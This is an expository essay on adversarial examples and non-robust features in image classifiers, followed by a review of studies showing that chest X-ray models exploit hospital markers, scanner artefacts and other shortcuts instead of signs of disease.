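Suppose two measurements separate frogs from trucks. Greenness averages 1 for frogs and −1 for trucks, with a standard deviation of 0.5. A faint texture averages 0.05 for frogs and −0.05 for trucks, with a standard deviation of only 0.01, so texture is more reliable. If the measurements vary independently along bell curves, the most accurate rule multiplies greenness by 4 and texture by 500 (each mean divided by its variance) and classifies the image as a frog when the sum is positive. A typical frog scores 4 + 25 = 29. Lowering its texture by 0.06 subtracts 30, so the rule classifies it as a truck. An attacker who could change only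 the greenness would have to lower it by more than 7 to get the same result.

Ilyas and colleagues prove that, for models of this kind, the vulnerability comes from a mismatch between the distance measure that limits the attacker and the one implied by the data. Which images count as similar is different for the network and for a person, and similarity is the notion that Quine found so hard to define.

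To test the idea on photographs, they used CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small pictures in ten classes, and proceeded as follows:

1. They trained an ordinary network on the correctly labelled photographs.
2. They chose a new class for each training photograph, either at random or by moving one place along the list of classes, so that every dog became a "frog" and every cat a "deer".
3. They altered each photograph very slightly until the network assigned it to the new class. If the attack had spread its allowance evenly, each colour value would have changed by less than 1% of its range.
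4. They replaced the original label with the new class.
5. They trained a second network from scratch on these pictures alone, then tested it on unaltered photographs with the original labels.

To a person, the second network's training data look like ordinary photographs with wrong labels. The researchers also ran the experiment on Restricted ImageNet, which sorts some of ImageNet's animal classes into nine broad groups.

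| Training data | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 | Accuracy on Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original photographs and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered photographs, random labels | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered photographs, labels moved one place | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Random guessing would score 10% on CIFAR-10. The 43.7% is the more impressive result because the visible content of the training pictures consistently pointed to the wrong answer. A network that had learned from that content would have called every dog in the test a frog. The second network gave such shifted answers only 16.2% of the time. When Ilyas and colleagues made the alterations with a network that resists attacks, the second network instead gave the shifted answer 65.5% of the time and the right one 5.8%. The useful information in the first case therefore came from the kind of change that fools ordinary networks.

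### Training without the fragile features

The other experiment removed the non-robust features instead of isolating them. Ilyas and colleagues first produced a robust network by training it on images altered to make it answer wrongly (adversarial training). For each original photograph, they then took an unrelated one and changed it until the robust network's last layer before the answer responded to both in nearly the same way. They gave the changed photograph the original's label. The resulting training set contained, as far as possible, only the features that the robust network used. As a control, they built a second set in the same way from an ordinary network. They then trained new networks on each set by the ordinary method.

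| Training | Unaltered test photographs | Under a small attack | Under an attack twice as large |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, original photographs | 95.25% | 4.49% | 0.0% |
| Adversarial, original photographs | 90.83% | 82.48% | 70.90% |
| Ordinary, pictures rebuilt from the robust network | 85.40% | 48.20% | 21.85% |
| Ordinary, pictures rebuilt from the ordinary network | 87.68% | 0.82% | 0.0% |

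Removing the fragile features made a network much harder to fool without any change to the training method, so the weakness comes at least partly from the data. The new network was also about 10 points less accurate on unaltered photographs, as one would expect if the missing features had been helping. However, the control network lost more than 7 points, so most of the drop may come from rebuilding the pictures. Adversarial training on the original photographs avoids this problem, and it lowered accuracy by about 4 points.

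### The objection that the labels leak

In August 2019 the online journal *Distill* published several replies, including Wallace's *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data* (2019), which argued that the first network's knowledge had leaked into the new labels and that the second network learned from it. Wallace trained a network on CIFAR-10 briefly, until it was right about 63% of the time, and had it label all 50,000 training photographs. He discarded every photograph it had labelled correctly. A new network trained on the remaining 18,768, all unaltered and mislabelled, classified 49.7% of the test photographs correctly.

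In a stranger version, Wallace took a network that classifies handwritten digits and ran it on pictures of clothes, so that a dress might be labeled an "8". Wallace then trained a new network on the clothes with these labels, and it classified real digits with 91% accuracy. Wallace concluded that this kind of copying from one model to another, called distillation, does not require adversarial changes.

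Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019) replied in *Discussion and Author Responses* that their experiments also work when the second network has a different design, so it can't be copying the first network's internal values. The second network can learn only the features that the first one used, and those features wouldn't help it classify new photographs unless they predicted the class. For example, a mediocre network might label a horse on a green background "frog". A second network that learns from this mistake will associate green with frogs, which is often correct.

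Given this answer, the claim that the features are predictive still holds. But Wallace's experiments limit what we can conclude from the result, because they show that the second network did not find the categories by itself. The first network had learned them from correct human labels. Engstrom and colleagues also note that networks can learn to classify photographs from their high-frequency component alone, the very fine detail that looks meaningless to people. This finding avoids the problem of leakage because it needs no first network.

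Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, showed that some attacks involve no useful features. He searched for changes that fooled one network while ten others still answered correctly. These attacks fooled their target 98.6% of the time but fooled a newly trained network only 0.8% of the time, whereas attacks made by the usual method fooled the new network 52.1% of the time. When he repeated the shifted-label experiment with these images, the network trained on them classified only 2.5% of ordinary photographs correctly. This also counts against a simple leakage explanation, because the labels again came from a trained network's answers, but the new network learned nothing useful about the real classes.

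Nakkiran's result with the usual attack was also weaker than the original. The second network was right 23.7% of the time and gave the shifted answer 40.4% of the time. When the changes were limited in a different way, the figures were 33.2% and 27.3%. Networks can evidently learn from the fragile features, but whether they rely more on these than on visible features depends on the details of the attack.

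He also trained a network to tell nearly black images from nearly white ones, with a tenth of the labels wrong. These data contain no fragile pattern. With pixel values from −1 to 1, a simple rule would withstand a change of 0.9 to every pixel, but the trained network reversed its answer for almost every image after a change of 0.01. Fitting the wrong labels had distorted its rule. Engstrom and colleagues accepted that adversarial examples can also come from such faults, and said they had never meant to deny it.

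### Ensembles and containments

The usual attack may also add faint traces of visible features. Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, measured this with a simple classifier that could use only robust features. Trained on the altered pictures with random labels, it got 23.5% of ordinary test photographs right, well above guessing. With the shifted labels it got 6.81%, which is below guessing. Visible features may therefore account for part of the 63.3% accuracy in the original experiment with random labels, but there is no sign that they contributed to the 43.7% with shifted labels.

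Goh's other comment, *Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features* (2019), asked what a fragile but useful feature might look like. He considered features that are weighted sums of pixel values, $f(x)=w\cdot x$, scaled to have a variance of 1. If $\epsilon$ limits the total change to an image, a feature's usefulness under attack is

$$\mathbb{E}\big[y\,f(x)\big]-\epsilon\,\lVert w\rVert$$

A feature's usefulness under attack is its ordinary usefulness minus the most that an attacker can take away. Large weights make a feature fragile because they magnify small changes. Goh split photographs of frogs and trucks into their main statistical components and found none that was both fragile and useful, but he could construct such features in two ways.

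An ensemble combines many weak and fragile signals. Suppose that each of 3,000 pixels is on average 0.01 brighter than mid-grey in frogs and 0.01 darker in trucks, and varies independently with a standard deviation of 0.2. Classifying by a single pixel would be right 52% of the time, and classifying by the average of all 3,000 would be right 99.7% of the time. Darkening every pixel by 0.02 would cause a typical frog to be classified as a truck. Nobody would notice the pattern by eye, although it predicts the class.

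A containment mixes a useful, robust feature with a useless, fragile one. For example, we could add the greenness of a picture to a fragile pattern unrelated to frogs. The mixture predicts frogs because of the greenness, and an attacker can reverse the prediction by changing the fragile pattern. The mixture meets the formal definition of a useful non-robust feature, but it contains no information that people had missed.

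Therefore, only an ensemble could be a discovery. Engstrom and colleagues argue that the experiment with shifted labels rules out containments, because the attack would reverse only the useless part and leave the greenness paired with the wrong label, so a network trained on such pictures would do badly on ordinary photographs. Goh agrees that the experiment separates ensembles from containments, but considers finding a definition that does so an open problem.

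### Other ways of training

In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) asked whether fragile, or non-robust, features help when a network learns without labels. They compared ordinary training with three alternatives: contrastive learning, in which a network learns to match altered copies of the same image; masked image modelling, in which it fills in hidden patches; and diffusion models, which learn to remove noise. They trained networks with each method on pictures rebuilt from either robust or non-robust features, then tested how well a simple classifier could sort images using what the networks had learned. They divided each accuracy by the accuracy the same method achieved with the original photographs.

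On CIFAR-10, the robust features kept at least 79% of normal accuracy under every training method, while the non-robust features kept as little as 31%. On Tiny-ImageNet, a collection of small photographs in 200 classes, the robust features kept 88.0% of normal accuracy with labels and 86.1% with a diffusion model, while the non-robust features kept 64.5% and 14.1%. Attacks also transferred well between networks of different designs trained with labels, but poorly between networks trained by different methods. Li and colleagues concluded that non-robust features are shortcuts tied to one way of training.

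They also questioned the robust features. Networks trained on the supposedly robust pictures had little resistance to a stronger attack than the one Ilyas and colleagues had used in their main test. In the worst case, the networks classified only 0.23% of the attacked images correctly.

The comparison is good evidence that non-robust features are less versatile than visible ones, but weaker evidence that they are unreal. Training a network to reconstruct whole pictures does little to make it preserve a faint pattern, even one that identifies the class perfectly. A rare sign of disease that covers a few pixels of an X-ray might fail the same test. Li and colleagues justify their test partly by saying that truly useful features, such as those people use, should work under many training methods. That is a reasonable expectation, but it makes the test harder for features unlike ours. A feature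 that is hard to learn without labels is also not necessarily a shortcut, which was defined earlier as a feature that fails under conditions the task was meant to cover.

### Research in 2025 and 2026

Researchers still don't agree on why adversarial examples exist. Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, attribute them to superposition, the way networks seem to represent more features than they have neurons by letting features share neurons. Sharing causes interference, which is usually small because few features are active at once. But an attacker can slightly change many features together until the interference adds up.

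Gorton and Lewis tested this in small networks that had to represent 100 features with 20 units, so that features shared units, which is called superposition. Networks with more superposition were generally easier to fool. Adversarial training reduced superposition, and the ordinary networks had about twice as much interference as the robust ones. In a real image classifier, they could test only whether robustness reduces superposition, and they had to measure superposition indirectly. The results supported their theory but don't establish that superposition is the main reason networks can be fooled.

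Their explanation also covers the experiment with wrong labels. They suggest that the second network learns because an attack contains interfering traces of many useful features inside the first network. If so, the information is real, but the pattern added to the picture gets its particular form from how the first network stores features. That would make the pattern similar to what Buckner calls a processing artefact.

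Work in 2026 has mostly refined the division between features and bugs. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) separates attacks that use non-robust features from "adversarial bugs", which don't. *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images* (2026) extends the original claim to medicine. It compares a robust and an ordinary network trained on organ scans, and describes the robust network's features as more anatomically meaningful. *Natural Jammers* (2026) argues that non-robust features can also mislead a network when nobody has altered the image, and identifies a set of ordinary test photographs on which robust networks do better than standard ones. So a feature that helps on average can still cause mistakes without an attacker.

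### A pattern in the data or in the world

These experiments show at most that some patterns invisible to people predict the labels of photographs the network has never seen. They do not show that the patterns are properties of the frogs and trucks themselves, because Ilyas and colleagues define a feature's usefulness relative to a distribution of data, which in practice means the collection that supplies both the training and the test images.

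If most of the frog photographs in a dataset were taken with cameras that leave a faint grid in the image, and most of the truck photographs were not, the grid would predict the class of held-out photographs. An attack could add the grid to a picture of a truck, and a second network could learn from the altered pictures to associate the grid with frogs. The attack would also transfer to any other network that had learned the same cue. The grid would therefore pass all these tests even though it is an artefact of the dataset.

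Ilyas and colleagues also tested their networks on CIFAR-10.1, a new test set that other researchers had built for the same ten classes. The networks trained on random and shifted labels scored 55% and 44%, so their success was not limited to one set of test pictures. But this check would miss a cue common to both sets, such as a method of compressing image files. A better test of the grid would be to photograph frogs and trucks with the same camera and see whether the feature still separated them. Experiments that only rearrange an existing collection cannot do this, however carefully researchers control them.

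### Comparing people with networks

Other experiments test how foreign the networks' categories are to people. In *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, Zhou and Firestone (2019) showed people pictures designed to fool networks, including some that earlier researchers had called totally unrecognizable, and asked them to pick the label the network had given. In eight experiments with five sets of images, people chose the network's label over the alternatives more often than chance. This suggests that at least some of the networks' mistakes are based on similarities that people can see.

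*What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* disputed this in 2020. It reported that agreement between people and networks was weak, varied a lot between images, and depended on which labels people were offered. Someone who has to pick "basketball" or "lawnmower" for an orange blob may choose "basketball" because of the colour, without seeing a ball. When the experimenters controlled for such factors, agreement dropped almost to chance. People seldom chose the machine's label, even for images on which several networks confidently agreed.

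The two studies conflict less than they first seem to, because guessing a machine's answer from a short list is much easier than sharing its category. In *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023) also found that subtle adversarial changes have some influence on people, so the boundary between what affects a network and what affects a person is not completely sharp.

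People can also ignore a visible, useful feature. In *Feature blindness*, Malhotra, Dujmović and Bowers (2022) trained people and networks to classify unfamiliar objects. Some of the objects' features predicted the category better than shape did. People concentrated on shape and overlooked many of the other features, including more predictive ones that the networks used. When several features predicted the category, people learned only one. Malhotra and colleagues suggest that the human bias towards shape may come from the limits of human vision and thought, while a network acquires whatever biases suit its training data.

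This finding is more relevant to possible discoveries than the invisible patterns are. The experimenters built the predictive features into the objects, so the features were certainly informative, and people still missed them. A person's failure to notice a cue is therefore poor evidence that the cue is uninformative. But the experimenters had also decided which features would count, and a researcher who finds an unfamiliar cue in real photographs has no guarantee that it counts.

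### Disputes that turned out to be label errors

*From ImageNet to Image Classification* (2020) traces part of the problem with ImageNet's labels to how people made them. The original annotators saw a picture with one proposed label and only had to confirm it, so they could approve a label that fitted one object without considering the others. To see what the original annotators had missed, the study collected a short list of plausible labels for each of 10,000 images and asked new annotators to choose one for every distinct object in the image.

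In *Are we done with ImageNet?*, Beyer, Hénaff and colleagues (2020) relabeled ImageNet's validation set using a more careful procedure. They found that, by then, a good classifier could predict the new labels better than the original labels did.

Beyer and colleagues also found that recent classifiers had improved much less when scored against the new labels than against the original ones. Part of the apparent progress may therefore have come from learning the quirks of the original labelling procedure.

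### Equal scores and different rules

A good test score also doesn't show which rule a network has learned. Two classifiers that are each right on 90% of 1,000 images could disagree on up to 200 of them if their mistakes are on different images. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) call a training procedure underspecified when it can produce models that score equally well on the standard test but behave differently in stress tests.

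Ilyas and colleagues found a near-tie of this kind. The networks trained on the two sets of rebuilt pictures scored 85.40% and 87.68% on ordinary photographs, so someone relying on that test alone would have chosen the second. Under the small attack, the first network was still right on 48.20% of the photographs and the second on 0.82%.

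## Chest X-ray models that relied on the wrong cue, and the tests that showed it

To find out whether a classifier relies on a quirk of its dataset, researchers need images taken under other conditions. Chest X-rays suit this test because hospitals use different machines, treat different patients and mark their films differently. If a model has learned to recognise the hospital instead of the disease, its accuracy should fall when these conditions change.

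### A rule that reads only the hospital

Suppose a team pools 5,000 scans from each of two hospitals. Pneumonia appears in 30% of the scans from hospital A and 2% of those from hospital B.

| | Pneumonia | No pneumonia |
|---|---|---|
| Hospital A | 1,500 | 3,500 |
| Hospital B | 100 | 4,900 |

Suppose a rule ignores the lungs and gives every scan from A the same high score and every scan from B the same low score. Its AUC is calculated by pairing each scan that shows pneumonia with each scan that doesn't, and counting the share of pairs in which the pneumonia scan scores higher, with a tie counted as half. There are 1,600 × 8,400 = 13,440,000 pairs. The rule is right in the 1,500 × 4,900 = 7,350,000 pairs where the pneumonia scan is from A and the other is from B, and wrong in the 100 × 3,500 = 350,000 pairs where the pneumonia scan is from B and the other is from A. The remaining 5,740,000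 pairs are ties because both scans come from the same hospital.

$$\text{AUC}=\frac{7{,}350{,}000+\tfrac{1}{2}\times 5{,}740{,}000}{13{,}440{,}000}\approx 0.76$$

Within either hospital every pair is a tie, so the AUC is exactly 0.5. Because the rule identifies only the hospital, it would not help a doctor at hospital A work out which of her patients is ill. A random held-out test would not reveal this, since its AUC would also be about 0.76.

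### Pneumonia in three hospital systems

In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) used 158,323 chest X-rays from the National Institutes of Health (NIH) Clinical Center, Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and a network of hospitals in Indiana. The labels marked pneumonia in 34.2% of the Mount Sinai scans, but only 1.2% of those from the NIH and 1.0% of those from Indiana.

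Part of this gap came from the patients. Most Mount Sinai scans were taken with portable machines, which staff bring to inpatients too unstable to travel to the radiology department, whereas all the Indiana scans were of outpatients. Another part came from the labels. Software derived the Mount Sinai labels from radiologists' written reports and counted a scan as positive even if the radiologist mentioned pneumonia only as a possibility.

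Zech and colleagues trained one network on NIH scans, one on Mount Sinai scans and one on both, then tested each on scans from patients not in its training data. The table gives the networks' AUCs and those of a rule that ranks scans only by how common pneumonia is at the hospital each came from.

| Training scans | NIH test | Mount Sinai test | Both pooled | Indiana test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 | 0.773 | 0.725 |
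| Mount Sinai | 0.717 | 0.802 | 0.862 | 0.756 |
| Both | 0.733 | 0.805 | 0.931 | 0.815 |
| None (hospital only) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.861 | – |

Much of the apparent improvement behind the network's 0.931 on the pooled test came from telling the two hospitals apart. Within each hospital, it did about as well as the network trained on that hospital alone, and the rule that uses no information from the lungs scored 0.861 on the same pooled test.

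The fall to 0.815 in Indiana shows that the pooled score overestimated how well the network would work elsewhere. But 0.815 was still the highest of the three Indiana scores, so training on both hospitals may also have taught the network something useful about pneumonia. The ranking of the three networks in Indiana is uncertain, because only 39 of the scans there were positive and the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.745 to 0.885.

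Zech and colleagues trained a separate network to identify the hospital, and it was right for 99.95% of the NIH scans and 99.98% of the Mount Sinai scans. Heat maps of what influenced the network highlighted the metal token that marks left or right. Covering the token would not have solved the problem, since on average about 36 of the 49 regions of an NIH scan were each enough to identify the hospital with at least 95% certainty. Differences in image processing or compression may explain this.

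Training on a single hospital doesn't avoid the problem either. At Mount Sinai, a network distinguished inpatient scans from emergency scans without error in 6,254 test images, and pneumonia was more common among the inpatients (41.1% against 32.8%). The two departments used machines from different manufacturers, and the emergency scans had inverted colours, with air shown in white. The researchers noticed this only when they went through the images by hand.

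A network can identify the hospital, but that doesn't prove that the pneumonia model did. To test this, Zech and colleagues built five training sets of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital. They kept the overall rate of pneumonia at 5% and changed only how the cases were divided between the hospitals. The third column below shows the result of the two-hospital calculation for each set.

| Pneumonia at Mount Sinai | Pneumonia at NIH | Hospital-only rule (calculated) | Network, pooled test | Network, Indiana |
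|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.76 | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.71 | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.50 | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.71 | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.76 | 0.849 | 0.683 |

When disease rates were equal at the hospitals that supplied the training data, the network did as well in Indiana as at those hospitals. The more closely the disease was tied to the hospital, the better the network scored on the pooled test. Its Indiana scores, however, were all lower than with equal rates. The Indiana figures have wide confidence intervals, but the pooled ones are precise and follow those of a rule that uses only the hospital, in both directions. This is stronger evidence than a heat map because the researchers changed the suspected cause and observed the effect. The experiment is close to the kind of intervention Buckner recommends for identifying artefacts.

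### COVID-19 and the worst possible dataset

Early in the pandemic, developers had few X-rays of patients with COVID-19. Many of them took their positive scans from one source and their negative scans from another, so any difference between the sources matched the diagnosis perfectly. Joseph Janizek, who helped investigate the resulting models, explained in an article by his department, the University of Washington's Allen School (2021), that the usual methods for weakening a misleading association do not work when the association is perfect.

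DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, rebuilt such a dataset with 112,120 negative scans from the NIH and 408 positive scans that other researchers had gathered from websites and figures in scientific papers. They also used a second dataset, which looked safer because its positive and negative scans came from the same region of Spain. They trained networks on each dataset and tested them on both.

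DeGrave and colleagues report nearly perfect average AUCs of 0.992 and 0.995 on new scans from the dataset the networks had trained on, but only 0.76 and 0.70 on the other dataset. They describe such a drop as a loss of half the predictive performance, which is right if performance is measured from 0.5, the AUC of guessing. Training on the regional dataset did not prevent the drop, perhaps because its two halves came from different years and a different range of hospitals.

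A model can do poorly on data from a new source for reasons other than relying on the wrong cue, and DeGrave and colleagues tested some of them. Simpler networks had the same problem, so excessive complexity wasn't the cause. Another possibility was that "positive" meant different things in the two datasets. Scans from published papers usually show visible disease, whereas the Spanish labels came from laboratory tests, and a patient can test positive with clear lungs. The performance gap remained when the researchers counted a Spanish scan as positive only if a radiologist had noted signs of COVID-19.

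The researchers used heat maps to identify the cues, and these often highlighted left-right markers, arrows, the edges of the image and the position of the shoulders. They then checked these cues by editing scans by hand. Swapping the markers between a positive and a negative scan raised the network's probability of COVID-19 for the negative scan from about one in a million to about 50%. The positive scan's probability fell only from 99.995% to 98.8%, so the marker was not the only cue. As a control, they swapped 1,000 random patches of the same size, and the marker had a significantly larger effect. Moving the shoulders of a negative scan up to the top corners also raised its probability, from about 0.001% to 0.8%. These single demonstrations show that a cue matters, but they don't measure how much it matters over the whole dataset.

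The networks did use some signs of disease. DeGrave and colleagues trained an image generator to turn negative scans into convincing positive ones, and positive scans into negative ones. It changed the markers and borders, but it also made the lungs cloudier or clearer, as a radiologist would expect. DeGrave told the Allen School that clinical use of the original models was probably "rare or nonexistent", since doctors usually diagnose COVID-19 with a laboratory test.

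Differences in contrast and sharpness can be harder to see than markers. They depend on the machine and its settings, and they affect the whole image, including the lungs. To look for them, Zhang, Griner and colleagues (2023), in *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts*, took 46,894 normal scans, split them at random into two groups and altered the contrast or sharpness of one group. Since none of the scans showed disease, a network could learn to tell the groups apart only by the alteration. The researchers then ran these "detective" networks on collections of COVID-19 scans.

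On COVIDx, a public collection, the sharpness detector separated positive from negative patients with an AUC of 0.84 and the contrast detector with an AUC of 0.81, although neither had been trained to recognize COVID-19. On three collections assembled by medical professionals, their AUCs were between 0.45 and 0.56. Zhang and colleagues also compared a diagnostic network trained on COVIDx with one trained on scans from Henry Ford Health in Michigan, where the positive and negative patients came from the same hospitals in the same months.

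| Training data | Internal test | Three external tests |
|---|---|---|
| COVIDx | 1.00 | 0.60, 0.61, 0.57 |
| Henry Ford | 0.78 | 0.77, 0.79, 0.75 |

Anyone choosing by the internal test would have picked a much worse model. The detectors can find only the two properties the researchers trained them to find, so a clean result does not rule out a different artefact.

### Shortcuts inherited from models trained without labels

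Image models trained without labels can also rely on the wrong cue. Developers increasingly train a large model on unlabelled images and then build several classifiers on top of it. Heise's *Smart Hans effect* reports that Kauffmann and colleagues (2025), a team led from the Technical University of Berlin, examined what such models responded to in X-rays of patients with and without COVID-19. The models sometimes responded to notes at the edge of the film, which led to misclassified scans. The team found a similar effect in a test with an image of wood.

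A classifier built on such a model can inherit the fault even if its own training data are good. Kauffmann and colleagues therefore recommend correcting the underlying model, so that every classifier built on it benefits. Their result also weakens Li and colleagues' argument that useful features should work under many training methods, because a note at the edge of a film can be easy to learn with or without labels and still not be a sign of disease.

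### Why passing at a new hospital is not proof

External validation exposed the cues used by the pneumonia and COVID-19 models because those cues stopped working at other hospitals, but it can't expose a cue that hospitals share. Doctors everywhere treat a collapsed lung (pneumothorax) by inserting a chest tube, which is easier to see on an X-ray than the collapse. *"Shortcuts" Causing Bias in Radiology Artificial Intelligence* (Banerjee, Bhattacharjee and colleagues, 2023) reports that networks trained on public X-rays have learned to associate the tube with a collapsed lung and tend to miss the condition when there is no tube.

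Suppose that in every hospital 80% of the scans with a collapsed lung show a tube and 2% of the others do. A rule that looks only for the tube will have an AUC of

$$0.8\times 0.98+\tfrac{1}{2}\,(0.8\times 0.02+0.2\times 0.98)=0.89$$

A model that relies on chest tubes will score 0.89 however many hospitals test it, but only 0.5 on patients who have just arrived in an emergency department and have no tubes. These are the patients who need the diagnosis. Testing at more hospitals doesn't reveal the problem, because each test still mixes treated and untreated patients. The model has to be tested separately on untreated patients.

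Zech and colleagues warn of the same problem with portable scanners, which hospitals generally use for sicker patients. In the COVID-19 study, DeGrave and colleagues showed that networks tested at new hospitals could still recognise a patient's sex and the direction of the X-ray beam, and that positive and negative patients were positioned differently in both datasets. They concluded that signs of disease accounted for only a minority of the networks' performance. That is plausible, but they did not measure how much of the remaining AUC came from these shared cues.

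A failure at a new hospital doesn't prove that the model relied on the wrong cue, either. The model may have learned a genuine sign that the new hospital's labels don't record or its older machines don't show. Ruling this out takes extra work, such as the relabelling of the Spanish scans.

### Masking the lungs

Another way to expose a wrong cue is to remove the part of the image where the disease would appear. In *Mask of Truth* (2025), Sourget, Hestbek-Møller and colleagues made five versions of 93,203 scans from PadChest, a Spanish collection: the full image, only the lungs, only a rectangle around the lungs, everything except the lungs, and everything except the rectangle. They trained networks on each version, then tested every network on all five.

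Networks trained and tested without the rectangle containing the lungs had an AUC of at least 0.74 for pneumonia, while a simple model given only the patient's sex, year of birth and the direction of the X-ray scored 0.60. Networks trained on full images did better on images without lungs than on images with only lungs for all five conditions tested. For pneumonia and two other conditions, they performed close to chance or below it on the images with only lungs.

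This strongly suggests that the networks relied on cues outside the lungs, but some of those cues may have been legitimate signs of disease. An enlarged heart is mostly outside the lungs, and fluid in the chest (pleural effusion) collects around them. A network may also do badly on cut-out lungs because its training included only full images. The mask's sharp edge could disturb nearby features.

The mask can even add a cue. In a parallel experiment on 1,345 photographs of the back of the eye, the network detected glaucoma best when only the optic disc, the area that doctors examine, was visible. The AUC was 0.78 with only the disc, 0.68 with the full image and 0.58 without the disc. Sourget and colleagues then enlarged the masks for one group of patients but not for the other. With only the disc visible, even the smallest enlargement raised the AUC to 1. The network could predict the diagnosis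 from the size of the mask, although the size of the disc alone is not a sign of glaucoma.

Masking also misses cues that lie inside the region it keeps. A difference in contrast between two machines affects the lungs as much as the corners of the film, and Zhang and colleagues note that shortcuts have survived in datasets cut down to lung tissue. Masking can also rule out a real discovery, because whoever draws the mask decides in advance where the disease can show. If a lung disease had an unknown effect on the shoulder muscles, a network that used that effect would fail this test for the same reason as one that relied on the hospital's marker.

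### Changing how strongly a model encodes age

Some cues can't be classified as right or wrong by their location. Age is one, because many diseases really are more common in older people. *Detecting shortcut learning for fair medical AI using shortcut testing* (Brown, Tomasev and colleagues, 2023) describes a method called ShorT for such cases. It counts the use of an attribute as a shortcut if it makes a model less fair without making it considerably more accurate.

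The method works as follows:

1. Train a network with two outputs, one for the disease and one for the patient's age, which share the same internal features.
2. Multiply the training signal from the age output by a chosen number. A positive number makes the shared features carry more information about age, and a negative number makes them carry less.
3. Repeat this with 25 different numbers, five times each, to get 125 networks.
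4. Measure how well one can predict age from each network's features, and how much its error rates differ between younger and older patients.
5. Check whether the networks that encode more about age are also less fair.

An ordinary network for detecting pleural effusion already encoded some information about age. Predicting a patient's age from its features gave an average error of 11.9 years, compared with 6.4 years for a network trained to predict age and 13.6 for always guessing the average. Brown and colleagues then applied ShorT to this dataset and to two altered versions of it, one biased by dropping some older patients without effusion and younger patients with it, and the other with ages balanced. They also tested a network for enlarged hearts, with race as the attribute, and one for acne. In the table, a positive correlation means that networks encoding more about the attribute were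 less fair.

| Task | Attribute | Correlation | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effusion, original data | age | 0.22 | 0.016 |
| Effusion, biased data | age | 0.67 | below 0.001 |
| Effusion, balanced data | age | −0.12 | 0.22 |
| Enlarged heart | race | 0.47 | below 0.001 |
| Acne | age | 0.18 | 0.075 |

The two altered datasets are a good check of the method because the researchers knew what it should find. They also show that encoding an attribute is different from misusing it. Among networks whose features predicted age about equally well (an error of 8.5 to 9.5 years), performance differed by an average of 1.6% per decade of age for those trained on balanced data and 47% for those trained on biased data.

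Brown and colleagues concluded that the acne network was unfair to older patients for some reason other than a shortcut. That conclusion is uncertain, because the correlation was nearly as large as for effusion and narrowly missed the usual threshold for significance. The method also requires researchers to choose an attribute beforehand and have it on record. It won't flag a network that relies on a hospital's marker if the resulting mistakes affect young and old equally. When removing age information from the features lowers accuracy, as happened with effusion, the test doesn't show whether the network lost a shortcut or a genuine sign that varies with age.

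Boland, Goatman and colleagues (2024), in *There Are No Shortcuts to Anywhere Worth Going*, looked for the network layers in which a shortcut's features appear. They found that a shortcut's visual complexity correlates with how deep in the network it appears and how much the network relies on it.

### Adding a disease to an image

An ideal test would add a single disease to a patient's scan and check which of a model's predictions change. *RoentMod* (Cooke, Jung and colleagues, 2026) presents an image editor that attempts this. The editor takes a real chest X-ray and a written description of a finding, and produces a version of the scan with that finding. Two radiology readers assessed 800 edited scans and judged about 93% of them realistic. The editor added six of the findings successfully in 89% to 99% of cases. It was less reliable with emphysema and small lung nodules, so the team left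 these out of the later tests.

They then edited scans of patients with no findings to add one disease, and ran several existing models that each predict many conditions. In every model, the added disease changed the predictions for others. For example, adding fluid in the lungs (oedema) changed the prediction for hernia. Even in Ark+, the model least prone to this, an added lung mass raised the predictions for the other findings by 20 to 58 percentile points. The models seem to have learned partly to recognise that a patient is ill, which is useful but doesn't identify the illness.

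Some of these changes may be correct, because the editor changes more than one thing. The readers saw an enlarged heart in 92% of the scans to which it had added oedema, and in 35% to 50% of the scans for each other finding. A model would be correct to report an enlarged heart where the readers saw one. As far as the readers could tell, these extra changes can't explain the hernia predictions, but they make the size of the effect hard to interpret. The editor also relies on the image generator RoentGen. Zhang and colleagues had found that their contrast detector separated RoentGen's synthetic scans from real ones almost perfectly, even though the synthetic scans looked convincing. A model might therefore be reacting to the generator's style as well as to the disease.

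Cooke and colleagues also used edited scans as training data. In internal tests, the new model's AUC was 3% to 19% higher than that of a similar model trained only on real scans. In external tests, it was higher for five of the six findings. But the edited scans introduced a smaller dataset artefact. Because each had only one disease added, the model tended to underestimate a disease when another was present.

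Editing tests are very good at showing that a known disease affects an unrelated prediction, but they are less suited to judging an unfamiliar sign. This is because someone has to describe the finding to the editing model, which must have learned what it looks like from its own training images.

### Recorded race as a contested case

Unlike the cues described so far, the one reported by Gichoya and colleagues has no explanation. *Reading Race* (2021; journal version 2022) showed that networks can identify patients' self-reported race from medical images alone, across several kinds of scan and different datasets. Radiologists can't easily do this, and there was no known reliable sign of race in such images.

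The networks' predictions match the race label, but it is unclear what in the image is connected to that label. The signal persists in data from different sites, so it can't be one hospital's marker. As with chest tubes, it could still come from something the sites have in common. It might reflect average differences in anatomy, illness and treatment, or how staff take the images. Race is a social category that can be linked to all of these.

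Two findings give some indirect support to the last possibility. Banerjee and colleagues cite evidence that Black and Hispanic patients in emergency departments tend to get lower-quality imaging for similar symptoms, and Zhang and colleagues showed that networks easily detect differences in contrast and sharpness. Neither finding shows that image settings explain the prediction of race, and Zhang and colleagues did not study race. A more direct test would be to scan patients from different groups on the same machine with the same settings and check whether the networks still predict race. Until the source is clear, this is an example of what Jensen calls mechanism uncertainty, in which a regularity is well supported but nobody knows what produces it.

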